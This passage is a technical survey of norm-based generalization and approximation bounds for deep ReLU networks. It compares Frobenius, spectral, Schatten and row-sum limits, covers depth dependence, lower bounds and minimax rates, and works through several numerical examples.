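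It remains to choose r. The shallow part has a complexity of order √(r/n) by Theorem 1, while the replacement error is of order √(ln(M/Γ)/r), both in units of BM. One grows with r and the other shrinks, and at the best r both are of order n^(−1/4). Corollary 1 of Golowich and colleagues combines this with Theorem 1. For a (1/γ)-Lipschitz loss, the complexity of the losses is at most a constant times

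(BM/γ) · min{ (ln n)^(3/4) · √(ln(M/Γ)) / n^(1/4), √(L/n) }

where a logarithm below 1 counts as 1. The first expression contains neither L nor h. If M and M/Γ stay bounded, some fixed number of examples is enough for any given accuracy, however large the network.

The first expression in the corollary falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for √(L/n). If we ignore the logarithm of n, the first expression is smaller only when L exceeds √n · ln(M/Γ). With 50,000 examples and M/Γ = 100, that is about 1,030 layers, or nearly 37,000 if we include the factor (ln n)^(3/4). The corollary has the square root of ln(M/Γ), but its proof gives the fourth root, which would lower the 1,030 layers to about 480. Either way, the corollary does not improve the numerical bound for networks of ordinary depth.

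### Treating the rest of the network as unknown

One could avoid the search for a nearly rank-one layer by treating the whole network as an arbitrary Lipschitz function of its input. Golowich and colleagues note that the resulting bound depends on depth only through the product of spectral norms, but falls only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as many examples.

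*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* treats everything after the first layer as an arbitrary Lipschitz function. The resulting guarantee depends on the Frobenius norm of the first matrix and the spectral norms of the others, with no separate dependence on depth, width or input dimension. However, the number of examples it requires grows exponentially in (BK₁/ε)², where K₁ is the product of those norms and ε is the accuracy. The paper also constructs a fixed Lipschitz function for which this exponential number is necessary. A polynomial guarantee therefore has to use more information about the later layers than their Lipschitz constant.

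### Restarting the peeling

Sellke removed the depth factor for many networks while keeping the 1/√n rate. The method uses a limit S_j on each layer's spectral norm as well as the limit M_j on its Frobenius norm, and applies both in the peeling argument.

For a given pattern of signs, let Z_l be the greatest length that the signed sum of the outputs of layer l can have, so that Z₀ is the length of the signed sum of the inputs. The proof of Theorem 1 peels off every layer to reach Z₀, then multiplies the variation of Z₀ with the signs by the full Frobenius product M. Sellke stops earlier, at some layer l. No output of that layer is longer than B·S₁…S_l, so reversing one sign changes Z_l by at most twice this length. The variation of Z_l therefore depends on the spectral limits, which can be much smaller than the Frobenius limits. We can then bound the mean of Z_l by restarting the peeling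 with a new λ.

If we peel k layers and stop at layer l, the same choice of λ as before gives

E Z_{l+k} ≤ m · ( E Z_l + B·S₁…S_l · √n · √(2 ln 2 · k) )

where m is the product of the Frobenius limits of the k layers. Let Q(l) be S₁…S_l divided by M₁…M_l, with Q(0) = 1. Each block of k layers then adds Q(l) · √(2 ln 2 · k) to the factor that multiplies BM/√n. Theorem 1 is the case of a single block that starts at the inputs, where Q is 1. Later blocks cost less because Q can only fall from layer to layer.

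With a suitable choice of restarting layers, Sellke obtains

R ≤ 15 · BM/√n · √( sum of Q(l) over the layers )

The sum grows in proportion to L if every S_j equals M_j, and the factor √L returns. If every S_j is half of M_j, the sum is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is below 2, so the bound no longer depends on depth. A ratio of 1/2 is a mild requirement. A matrix with four equal singular values has this ratio, and the identity matrix of size 1,024 has a ratio of 1/32.

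Because of the constant 15, the theorem multiplies BM/√n by 21.2 in the example with a ratio of 1/2, and so improves on Theorem 1 only beyond about 295 layers. We can get a smaller factor by returning to the inequality for a single block and restarting after every layer. The blocks then add √(2 ln 2) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is at most 2.36, so the factor is at most 3.36.

| Depth L | Theorem 1 | Sellke's theorem, ratio 1/2 | Restart after every layer, ratio 1/2 |
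|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.72 | 21.2 | 3.35 |
| 50 | 9.33 | 21.2 | 3.36 |
| 300 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 3.36 |
| 1,000 | 38.2 | 21.2 | 3.36 |

Longer blocks are better when the ratio is closer to 1. If the ratio is 0.99 in every layer, restarting every 125 layers keeps the factor below 19.5 at any depth. The factor in Theorem 1 reaches 19.5 at about 244 layers.

These bounds assume limits fixed before training. For Theorem 1, a single sequence of classes was enough to cover every trained network, but Sellke's bound depends on the ratio at each layer. If we allow 20 possible limits for each ratio, there are 20^L combinations to cover, and the confidence term gains a part of order √(L/n). With 50 layers, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the whole term is about 0.04. The bound therefore depends on √L again, but without the factor BM. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) mentions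 a similar increase for a bound with limits on both norms and ranks.

### Why the norm product cannot be removed

The chain of single neurons also gives a lower bound. Any network class with Frobenius limits M₁, …, M_L contains the functions Mσ(q·x) and −Mσ(q·x) for every unit vector q. In the network that computes either function, one first-layer neuron has incoming weights M₁q, and its output passes through a chain of single connections with weights M₂, M₃ and so on. The sign of the last weight determines the sign of the function, and all other weights are zero.

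These functions can fit random signs almost as well as linear functions can. For a given pattern of signs, let v be the signed sum of the inputs and let q point along v. Since z = σ(z) − σ(−z) for every number z,

|v| = Σ sᵢ q·xᵢ = Σ sᵢ σ(q·xᵢ) − Σ sᵢ σ(−q·xᵢ)

At least one of the two sums on the right has an absolute value of |v|/2 or more. We pick the neuron with that sum, which points along q or −q, and set the sign of the last weight so that the result is positive. The best score in the class is therefore at least M|v|/2 before dividing by n. Khintchine's inequality, a standard result about random signs, shows that the average of |v| is at least 1/√2 times the square root of its average square. If all inputs have length B, that square root is B√n, and so

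R ≥ BM / (2√2 · √n)

for every network with at least two weight matrices. The constant is about 0.35. When the two inputs coincide, as in one of the earlier linear examples, the ratio in Khintchine's inequality is exactly 1/√2.

Any bound on R must therefore include the factors B, M and 1/√n from Theorem 1. Only the remaining factor is uncertain, and it lies between 0.35 and √(2 ln 2 · L) + 1. In the ten-layer example with M = 6.19, Theorem 1 guarantees a complexity of at most 0.05 with 342,000 examples. The lower bound shows that at least about 1,900 are needed for this if the inputs have length 1.

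Every matrix in the chain has rank one, so its Schatten norms are all equal and the same argument works for a limit on any of them. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had already proved a lower bound of this form for spectral norms, with an unspecified constant. Their bound holds for any set of inputs, with the square root of the sum of their squared lengths in place of B√n. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, obtain the constant 1/(2√2) for networks with a limit on the sum of absolute weights entering each neuron. They use the same identity but keep both neurons, so that the network computes an exactly linear function. Under a Frobenius limit, two equal neurons would have to share each layer's norm, which would shrink the output by a factor of √2 per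 layer. Keeping only one neuron, chosen for each pattern of signs, avoids that loss.

A lower bound on R does not always give a lower bound on the number of examples needed for learning. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, illustrate this with linear predictors. Making R smaller than γ takes of order (BM/γ)² examples, but the fat-shattering dimension at margin γ is only of order the smaller of (BM/γ)² and d. With BM/γ = 100 and d = 10, these are of order 10,000 and 10. They differ because R grows with the size of the predictions, whereas a loss between 0 and 1 does not depend on how far a prediction lies beyond the margin. For a bounded loss, a lower bound on the fat-shattering dimension is therefore more convincing.

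### Which norms can remove the width

Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every Schatten norm. If each layer has a Schatten p-norm of at most M_j, then for some choice of inputs and some loss with slope 1/γ, their Theorem 7 shows that the complexity of the losses is at least a constant times

(BM/γ) · h^max(0, 1/2 − 1/p) / √n

where M is now the product of the Schatten limits. For the Frobenius norm, p is 2 and the power of h is zero. For p = 4 the factor is h^(1/4), and for the spectral norm it is √h, or 32 for a width of 1,024.

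The proof uses inputs that point along h coordinate axes, with about n/h examples on each axis. The first matrix is diagonal, and its activation outputs the largest coordinate of the result. The random signs on each axis sum to about √(n/h) in absolute value, and the network can add this amount to its total for every axis where the sum is positive. Under a spectral limit of 1, all h diagonal weights can equal 1, so the total is of order h · √(n/h) = √(hn). Under a Frobenius limit of 1, the squared weights can sum to at most 1, so h equal weights are at most 1/√h each and the total falls to order √n.

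An activation that picks out the largest coordinate is not element-wise, so this construction does not apply to ReLU networks. Vardi and colleagues raise another objection: the theorem concerns R, and so might not affect learning with a bounded loss. They settle the question for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by bounding the fat-shattering dimension itself. Suppose that the hidden matrix has a spectral norm of at most S₁ and the output weights a length of at most M₂. If the input dimension is large enough, the class can label a constant times

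(B·S₁·M₂/γ)² · h

points in every possible way with margin γ, provided that this number exceeds a certain threshold. The number of examples required for learning then grows in proportion to the width, even though the spectral norm stays fixed.

Without the ReLU, the network would be a linear predictor, with no dependence on width. A random matrix shows what the ReLU changes. An h × h matrix whose entries are 1/√h with random signs has a spectral norm of about 2 for large h, because the signs largely cancel. Replacing each entry by its absolute value removes the cancellation and raises the spectral norm to √h. The ReLU is half the sum of a number and its absolute value, so applying it to each entry raises the norm to about √h/2. For h = 1,024, the spectral norm rises from about 2 to about 16. The Frobenius norm of the original matrix was already 32, so a Frobenius limit allows for this possible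 growth from the start.

Vardi and colleagues prove that if M₁ limits the Frobenius norm of the hidden matrix, then on the order of (B·M₁·M₂/ε)² examples, up to logarithms of n, are enough to reduce R to ε at any width. For ReLU networks this follows from the earlier peeling bounds, but the proof by Vardi and colleagues covers any element-wise Lipschitz activation with σ(0) = 0, including tanh. If d is at least h, a matrix with h rows and spectral norm S₁ can have a Frobenius norm as large as S₁√h, and substituting this for M₁ gives the same factor h as the lower bound.

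A spectral limit is enough in some exceptional cases, such as when the activation is very smooth, and these cases show what the lower bound depends on. Vardi and colleagues replace the ReLU with a smooth curve that approaches it as a sharpness parameter r grows. If B·S₁ = 1, their bound on R is 2.03·M₂/√n for r = 1 and about 13,700·M₂/√n for r = 3. The bound does not depend on width for any fixed r, but it grows extremely fast as the curve approaches the kink of the ReLU.

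Convolutional networks are another exception, because they apply the same small set of weights to many patches of the input. The weights in different rows therefore cannot vary independently, unlike those in the random matrix. For networks with one convolutional layer and a linear output, Vardi and colleagues replace the width with the largest number of patches that contain any one input coordinate, which is 1 if the patches do not overlap. If the network outputs the maximum over all patches instead, the number of examples gains a factor of ln h, which they show is necessary.

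The Frobenius upper bound may also be larger than necessary when the input dimension d is small. For sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, Vardi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the fat-shattering dimension of order (BM/γ)√d, up to logarithmic factors, as long as d is well below (BM/γ)². If BM/γ = 1,000 and d = 100, the lower bound is of order 10,000 and the upper bound is of order 1,000,000. They could not determine which bound is closer to the truth.

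All of these bounds assume a limit on how far the weights lie from zero. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* instead limits their Frobenius distance from another fixed matrix, such as the random initial weights. For one hidden layer with a smooth element-wise activation, it obtains a bound that does not depend on network size. If an arbitrary Lipschitz function follows the weight matrix instead, no such bound exists, even when the fixed matrix has a very small spectral norm. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proves lower bounds for two-layer networks with a limit on this Frobenius distance.

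### The remaining gap in depth

Under a Frobenius limit, the question about depth is still open for networks whose early layers are nearly, but not exactly, of rank one. Suppose that in every hidden layer the squared Frobenius norm is 1 + η times the squared spectral norm, so that η = 0 means rank one. Three upper bounds then apply. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they multiply BM/√n by the following factors:

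- √L, from Theorem 1;
- √(2/η), from Sellke's theorem, since the sum of the Q(l) is at most about 2/η when η is small;
- 1 + √(ηn), from replacing the first matrix by one of rank one, which changes the output by at most BM√η and leaves a linear predictor followed by a function of one variable.

If η is a fixed number such as 1, Sellke's bound matches the lower bound up to a constant. If η is below 1/n, the rank-one replacement matches it up to logarithms. Between these values, none of the three upper bounds does. For a network with 50 layers and 50,000 examples, √L is the smallest factor when η is between about 0.001 and 0.04, that is, when the Frobenius norm exceeds the spectral norm by 0.05% to 2%. With the same number of examples, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is widest when η is about √(2/n), or 0.006, and the network has more than about 316 layers. The upper bound is then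 about 18 times BM/√n, before constants and logarithms. The lower bound is 0.35 times BM/√n at every depth, and it is not known whether the complexity of such networks increases with L.

Recent work does not appear to have closed this gap. Maiale and colleagues use a different norm, but their bounds leave the same gap, with √L in the upper bound and no L in the lower one. Shilton, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing Kernel Banach Space Models for Neural Networks*, derive a bound that depends on neither width nor depth, but it holds only for weights and biases below a certain threshold. Their general bound grows exponentially with depth. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* still quotes the Frobenius bound with its √L factor. It also describes other researchers' bound for networks with limited norms and ranks, which contains a constant raised to the power L. Those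 researchers conjecture that a more careful analysis could remove this factor. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), which studies a related class of deep networks, the explicit dependence on depth is almost always at most √L or L, depending on the size of a norm parameter, up to constants and logarithms.

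## What prediction error does a norm budget guarantee?

The bounds on R limit the gap between training loss and expected loss, but a small gap does not make a network accurate. A network whose weights are all zero has a small gap and predicts zero for every input. A tight norm limit can cause a milder version of this problem by excluding every network that fits the target.

Suppose the target is |x|, with x uniform on [−1, 1], and the network has two weight matrices and no biases. Every such network computes aσ(x) + bσ(−x) for some a and b, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |a| + |b| is at most the norm product M. The target has a = b = 1, so it needs M = 2, although its slope is never steeper than 1. For a smaller M, the best choice is a = b = M/2, which gives a mean squared error of (1 − M/2)²/3, or 0.083 for M = 1 and 0.021 for M = 1.5. Extra layers do not remove the requirement, at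 least for a related norm. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained neural networks* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2022) cites a proof that no ReLU network of any size computes |x| with a budget below 2 in that norm.

Raising the norm limit M reduces this error but loosens the bound on the gap. If that bound adds 0.1·M, the total is smallest at M = 1.4, where it is 0.17. With four times as many examples, the bound adds only 0.05·M, and the best M rises to 1.7.

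### Estimation error and approximation error

The excess risk of a learned predictor is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, f*. For squared loss, f* outputs the average label for each input, and the excess risk of any f equals the average of (f(x) − f*(x))². Let f̂ be the network in the class with the lowest training loss, and f̃ the one with the lowest expected loss. The excess risk of f̂ is the sum of four differences:

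- the expected loss of f̂ minus its training loss;
- the training loss of f̂ minus the training loss of f̃;
- the training loss of f̃ minus its expected loss;
- the expected loss of f̃ minus the expected loss of f*.

The difference between the two training losses cannot be positive, because f̂ has the lowest training loss in the class. The differences between training and expected loss are each at most the largest gap in the class, in either direction. Therefore

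excess risk ≤ 2 · (largest gap) + (expected loss of f̃ − expected loss of f*)

The gap term is the estimation error, which comes from having only n examples. The rest is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data.

Huang and colleagues bound the estimation error with the Rademacher bound of Golowich and colleagues. They scale the data so that inputs have length at most 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1, and clip the network's output to the same range as the labels. The squared loss then lies between 0 and 4 and changes at most four times as fast as the prediction. At a fixed depth, the estimation error is of order K/√n, where K is the norm budget.

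The split assumes that training finds f̂. If it stops at a network with a higher training loss, the difference is a third term, the optimisation error. In their 2026 review, Jiao and colleagues describe analyses that bound all three terms, mostly for special architectures. One analysis gives a nearly optimal rate for many small logistic networks in parallel, trained by gradient descent.

### A budget that includes biases

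Approximating a general function requires biases, since a bias-free ReLU network always outputs zero at x = 0. Huang and colleagues therefore count them in the budget. If layer j has weight matrix W_j and bias vector b_j, and the output layer has no bias, they require

|W_L| · √(|W₁|² + |b₁|² + 1) · … · √(|W_{L−1}|² + |b_{L−1}|² + 1) ≤ K

where |W_j| is the Frobenius norm. This is the norm product of the augmented network, in which b_j is an extra column of W_j that multiplies a constant 1. Each hidden matrix also needs an extra row of zeros ending in a 1, which passes the constant on to the next layer, and that entry adds 1 to the squared norm. With the constant appended, the input has length at most √2, so the Rademacher bound applies with K in place of M and an extra factor of √2.

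The added 1 can make K much larger than M when the layers have small norms. In the ten-layer example with a norm of 1.2 in every layer, M is 6.19. With zero biases, the formula gives K = 66, because each of the nine hidden layers contributes √2.44, or 1.56, instead of 1.2. If we scale every hidden matrix up to a norm of 10 and the output matrix down to compensate, the function stays the same and K falls to 6.5. Non-zero biases make this rescaling less effective, because scaling up one layer also scales up the biases of all later hidden layers.

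### How large a budget does a smooth target need?

The approximation theorem of Huang and colleagues applies to targets on the unit cube with Hölder smoothness α. For α ≤ 1, the target must be bounded, and f(x) and f(y) must differ by at most a constant times |x − y|^α. When α = 1, this means the slope is bounded. For larger α, we write α = r + β, where r is a whole number and 0 < β ≤ 1. The target must then have bounded derivatives up to order r, and the derivatives of order r must satisfy the same difference condition with exponent β.

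For every such target and every K ≥ 1, there is a network with budget K and

L = 2⌈log₂(d + r)⌉ + 3

weight matrices whose error at every input is at most a constant times K^(−2α/(dL + 2)). Its width must be at least of order K^((2d + α)/(dL + 2)). (Huang and colleagues count hidden layers, of which there are L − 1.)

The proof constructs the network using a grid over the cube, with neighbouring points 1/N apart. At each grid point, a small network multiplies a Taylor polynomial of the target by a hat function, which is 1 at that point and falls to 0 at the neighbouring ones. For α = 1, the polynomial is the target's value at the grid point. The sum of the small networks approximates the target with an error of order N^(−α).

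The hats and polynomials require multiplication, which a ReLU network can only approximate. The construction uses the identity

xy = 2( ((x + y)/2)² − (x/2)² − (y/2)² )

and replaces each square by an average of k shifted ReLUs. For x between 0 and 1, this average is within 1/(2k²) of x². It needs a budget of 3 when k = 1, and the budget falls towards 2.31 as k grows. Here extra width improves the accuracy at no cost in norm.

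Extra depth requires a larger norm budget. Jiao, Wang and Yang compare this average with Yarotsky's deep construction of x², using a budget based on the absolute weights entering each neuron. With ten hidden layers, Yarotsky's network has an error of at most 2^(−12), or about 0.00024, and they estimate its budget at about 37. One hidden layer with 46 neurons is as accurate with a budget of 3. The wide network is therefore the better choice under a norm budget, even though the deep one is better when judged by parameter count.

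Multiplying d + r numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂(d + r)⌉ rounds, and each round uses two hidden layers. The hats use another two hidden layers, and the output matrix brings the total to L layers.

The N^d small networks run side by side, so each weight matrix of the full network consists of about N^d blocks. Squared Frobenius norms add across blocks, so each matrix norm grows by a factor of N^(d/2), and the product over L matrices grows by a factor of N^(dL/2). The hats have slope N, which adds another factor of N. The budget K is therefore of order N^(dL/2 + 1), so an error of N^(−α) is of order K^(−2α/(dL + 2)).

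### Choosing K for a given number of examples

Squaring the approximation error gives its contribution to the excess risk, K^(−4α/(dL + 2)). Setting this equal to K/√n gives the best budget, and with high probability

excess risk ≤ constant · n^(−2α/(dL + 2 + 4α))

If d = 2 and α = 1, then r = 0 and the network has five weight matrices. The squared approximation error is K^(−1/3), so the best budget is K = n^(3/8) and the excess risk is of order n^(−1/8). The width must be at least of order K^(5/12), which is n^(5/32) at this budget.

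The construction fixes the depth, and each extra layer worsens the guarantee's exponent because the small networks add to the norm of every matrix. Width only has to exceed its threshold. Ignoring constants, the threshold for 50,000 examples is about 5 neurons and the best K is about 58. A network with 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer has about 300 million parameters but the same guarantee. We tune only K to n, and K controls the size of the class as the parameter count does in older theories.

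The minimax rate is the fastest rate any learning method can achieve for the worst target in the class. For Hölder targets it is n^(−2α/(2α + d)), which is n^(−1/2) in the example. Halving an error of order n^(−1/2) takes 4 times as many examples, but halving one of order n^(−1/8) takes 2⁸ = 256 times as many.

The guarantee improves as the smoothness α increases. For d = 2, it goes from n^(−1/8) at α = 1 to n^(−1/6) at α = 2. It cannot be better than n^(−1/2) for any α, because the estimation error K/√n falls no faster than that for any fixed K. The minimax rate, by contrast, approaches n^(−1) as α grows.

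The constants are also very large. For d = 2 and α = 1, the formula in the proof gives a budget of about 10¹⁰ even for N = 1, a grid too coarse for a useful approximation. K/√n then falls below 1 only with more than 10²⁰ examples. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales with n, but does not give a usable error bound for a real data set.

### Rates based on the number of parameters

Older analyses achieve the minimax rate, up to logarithms, by limiting the number of parameters P. The squared approximation error is then of order P^(−2α/d) and the estimation error is of order P/n. These orders are equal at P = n^(d/(2α + d)), which gives a total error of order n^(−2α/(2α + d)). In the example, this P is √n, or about 224 parameters for 50,000 examples.

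A bound based on the number of parameters P is useful only when P is well below the number of training examples n. For the plain network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, P/n is about 35. The norm-based bound covers networks of this size, but it shrinks much more slowly as n grows.

Part of the difference comes from the estimation error. A bound on R covers the whole class, including functions far from the target. With enough data, least-squares training selects a function close to the target, and the losses of such functions differ little from the loss of f*. Localised complexity measures therefore count only functions within a small distance of a reference function, which is why the parameter-count bound contains P/n instead of √(P/n). With √(P/n), the rate in the example would be n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2).

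### Is the slow rate a property of norm limits?

Combining networks in parallel can greatly increase the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Suppose we add the outputs of ten networks with five layers each, where every matrix has norm 1 and there are no biases. Each matrix of the combined network has norm √10, so the product is 10^(5/2), or about 316. If we instead define a matrix's norm as the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one neuron, and the original matrices again have norm 1, only the output layer's norm grows, and the product is 10.

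Jiao, Wang and Yang used this row-sum norm before Huang and colleagues used the Frobenius norm. With the same kind of grid, the row-sum budget is of order N^(d + 1), with a factor of N^d from the output layer and a factor of N from the slope of the hats. The approximation error therefore scales as K^(−α/(d + 1)), with an exponent that does not depend on depth. According to the 2026 review, the corresponding excess risk for bounded labels is of order n^(−α/(d + 1 + 2α)), or n^(−1/5) for d = 2 and α = 1. The next table gives the factor by which the number of examples must grow to halve the guaranteed error when α = 1.

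| Input dimension d | Frobenius budget | Row-sum budget | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 131,072 | 128 | 8 |
| 8 | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 2,048 | 32 |

Maiale and colleagues extend the row-sum results to other non-polynomial activations whose slopes are between 0 and 1 almost everywhere. They also give a version for networks with randomly sampled weights and biases.

Networks with a single hidden layer can achieve much better rates. *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLUᵏ neural networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) proves nearly optimal regression rates for deep or shallow networks with more parameters than examples. For shallow networks, a companion paper, *Nonparametric regression using over-parameterized shallow ReLU neural networks* (2023), combines sharper approximation estimates with localised complexity. The 2026 review reports that this gives the minimax rate,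 up to logarithmic factors, whenever α is below (d + 3)/2. For d = 2 and α = 1, that rate is n^(−1/2). The norm in that result is the sum over all neurons of the absolute value of the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming weight vector. Apart from the treatment of biases, limiting this sum is equivalent to limiting the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms.

We can add three layers to a network with two weight matrices and no biases without changing its output. To do this, we split the output into a positive and a negative part, carry both through the extra hidden layers, and subtract them at the end, which multiplies the norm product by at most 4. A class of five-layer networks therefore approximates every target at least as well as a class of two-layer networks with a quarter of the budget. Huang and colleagues' exponent worsens with depth because of how they build the network,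 so n^(−1/8) is not a limit on what networks with a Frobenius budget can learn.

A real limit on approximation does exist, and Jiao, Wang and Yang derive it from Rademacher complexity. A short version of the argument takes n inputs on a regular grid. Whatever the random signs, some Hölder function has a bump with the matching sign at each input, and the bumps can have height c·n^(−α/d) for some constant c. If a class of networks approximates every such function to within ε, its Rademacher complexity must be at least c·n^(−α/d) − ε. But the complexity is at most of order K√(L/n). Choosing n so that this upper bound equals half the height of a bump shows that, when d > 2α,

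ε ≥ constant · (K√L)^(−2α/(d − 2α))

The same argument works for a Frobenius budget, because the upper bound on R has the same form. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is wide. For d = 4 and α = 1, the lower bound on the error is of order K^(−1) if we ignore depth. The construction achieves an error of order K^(−1/5) with a row-sum budget and K^(−1/15) with a Frobenius budget.

Huang and colleagues state that neither the approximation half nor the estimation half of their analysis is known to be sharp, and they leave matching lower bounds open. They also consider it largely open whether localised complexity gives faster rates for deep norm-limited networks of unlimited width. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses local complexity to prove an optimal rate for deep networks fitted by least squares, when the target function's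 Fourier transform satisfies a decay condition. Its complexity bound is for networks limited in width and depth as well as in other ways.

### Targets built from functions of few variables

For a general target, all these rates are poor in high dimensions because there are N^d grid cells. The main result of Huang and colleagues concerns targets with more structure, which they call sparse compositional functions. Such a function is a network of simpler functions, each of which takes only a few of the previous level's outputs as its inputs. In a binary tree with d = 8 inputs, for example, four functions each combine two inputs, two more combine the four results in pairs, and a last one combines the remaining two. The tree has log₂ d = 3 levels, and each function has two variables.

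A network can approximate each of these functions separately, using a grid in two dimensions instead of eight, and then connect the pieces in the same pattern. If every function in the tree has α = 1, one level needs a budget of order N⁶ for an error of order 1/N, as in the earlier example with d = 2. Connecting J levels multiplies their budgets, so the total budget K is of order N^(6J). The total error stays of order 1/N, because a function with bounded slope magnifies an error in its inputs by at most a constant. In terms of K, this error is of order K^(−1/(6J)), and the excess risk is of order n^(−1/(6J + 2)).

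The table compares the exponents for α = 1. An entry of 1/20 means that the error falls as n^(−1/20).

| Input dimension d | Any target, Frobenius budget | Binary tree, Frobenius budget | Any target, minimax | Binary tree, parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1/39 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 1/91 | 1/26 | 1/9 | 1/2 |
| 1,024 | 1/11,779 | 1/62 | 1/513 | 1/2 |

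With the tree structure, the exponent depends on log₂ d instead of d, and the constant in front of the approximation error grows only polynomially with d. Even so, halving the guaranteed error for a tree with eight inputs takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many examples. Analyses based on parameter counts give a rate of n^(−1/2) for every d, up to logarithms, because parameter counts add across the levels of the tree, whereas the norm budget multiplies.

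The general theorem allows functions with different numbers of variables and different smoothness, and the least favourable one determines the rate. Smoothness below 1 at a later level is particularly harmful because it can magnify errors from earlier levels. For example, a function that behaves like √z near zero has α = 1/2 and can turn an input error of 0.01 into an output error of 0.1. The theorem therefore multiplies each function's smoothness by that of every later function on the path to the output, counting any later function's smoothness above 1 as 1.

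Another case is the multi-index model g(Ax), in which a matrix A reduces the d inputs to s numbers before g acts on them. Huang and colleagues treat this as two levels and obtain a rate that depends on s but not on d. For s = 2 and α = 1, this rate is n^(−1/16). Multiplying the first weight matrix by A improves it to n^(−1/8), since this removes the extra level and changes the budget by only a constant factor.

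Huang and colleagues argue that their theory applies widely because every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently has a sparse compositional form. But that form may have many levels, and the exponent 1/(6J + 2) shrinks as J grows. The guarantee is useful mainly for targets with few levels and smooth functions at each level.

### Functions that need a third layer

Upper bounds cannot show that deeper networks learn a function from fewer examples, since the bound for shallow networks might be loose. Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove such an advantage for networks with three weight matrices over those with two. They put no limit on width, and measure a function by the smallest sum of squared weights and biases among networks of depth L that compute it, divided by L. If this value is ρ, the product of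 the Frobenius norms of the minimising network's weight matrices is at most ρ^(L/2).

Each input in their example is a pair of random d-dimensional unit vectors, u and v. The target is a sawtooth wave applied to √d · (u·v), with 3d cycles between −1 and 1. A network with three weight matrices can approximate it at a cost of order d^(5/2), using one hidden layer for the inner product and the other for the sawtooth. Rademacher bounds then show that on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples suffice for the lowest-cost network with a small enough training loss to achieve an error of ε. Parkinson and colleagues expect that far fewer are needed.

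With two weight matrices, even a rough approximation of this target has a cost that grows exponentially with d. A learner could in principle still choose a network with such enormous weights, but the proof shows that norm-based learning will not do so unless it has a very large number of examples. With probability at least 1/2, some two-layer network fits all n training examples exactly at a cost of at most about 45·n^((d + 3)/(d − 1)). A learner that trades training loss against cost never selects a network with a higher cost than this one, which already has zero training loss. If n is less than exponential in d, the selected network's cost is too low for it to approximate the target, so its expected squared error stays above 0.0001, even if someone who knows the true distribution picks the best trade-off.

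Two-layer networks have no such advantage over three-layer networks. Parkinson and colleagues show that, for inputs of the same kind, if two-layer networks can learn a target from a number of examples polynomial in d, three-layer networks can too. For a fixed accuracy in high dimensions, the number of examples three-layer networks need grows at most as roughly the sixth power of the number two-layer networks need.

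The slope of the sawtooth target grows on the order of d^(3/2), so the target does not belong to a Hölder class with fixed bounds. It is an open question whether three-layer networks have the same advantage for targets with bounded slope. Parkinson and colleagues also assume that the learner finds an optimal or nearly optimal trade-off between loss and norm, and leave open how training affects the comparison.

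## Do other ways of measuring the weights give better bounds?

The Frobenius norm product M is a poor measure of a deep network whose layers have high rank. Suppose every weight matrix has rank r and its r non-zero singular values all equal 1. No layer lengthens any vector, but each has a Frobenius norm of √r, so M = r^(L/2). *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* points out that the number of examples required therefore grows as M² = r^L. For rank 10 and ten layers, this factor is 10¹⁰. Sellke's theorem removes the factor √L for such networks but keeps M.

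In this example, the product of the spectral norms is 1 at any depth. However, limiting only the spectral norms is not enough, because the number of training examples needed can still grow with the width. Bounds based on spectral norms therefore include a second quantity for each layer.

### Spectral norms and covering numbers

Let S_j and M_j now be the spectral and Frobenius norms of the j-th weight matrix, and let S be the product of the spectral norms. Let T_j be the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows. At margin γ, the 2017 bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is of order

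(BS / (γ√n)) · ( (T₁/S₁)^(2/3) + … + (T_L/S_L)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

up to logarithms of n and the width.

The proof uses covering numbers. A cover of a class at scale ε is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on the training inputs (in root mean square). The covering number N is the size of the smallest such set. If the functions in the cover have outputs of size at most c, a standard lemma for finite classes gives

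R ≤ ε + c√(2 ln N / n)

The earlier example, functions of one variable with bounded slope, had a cover of about ten billion functions at scale 0.1. With c = 1 and 50,000 examples, the second term is still only 0.03. A smaller scale ε needs a larger cover. A refinement called Dudley's integral combines all scales.

To cover a single layer, the proof uses the fact that its matrix is a weighted average of matrices with one non-zero entry each. Replacing the layer's matrix with the average of k random draws from these matrices changes the layer's output by about T_j·b/√k, where b is the length of the layer's inputs. Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about (T_j·b/ε)² draws. Each draw has only about 2h² possible results, so ln N is about (T_j·b/ε)², up to a factor logarithmic in the width.

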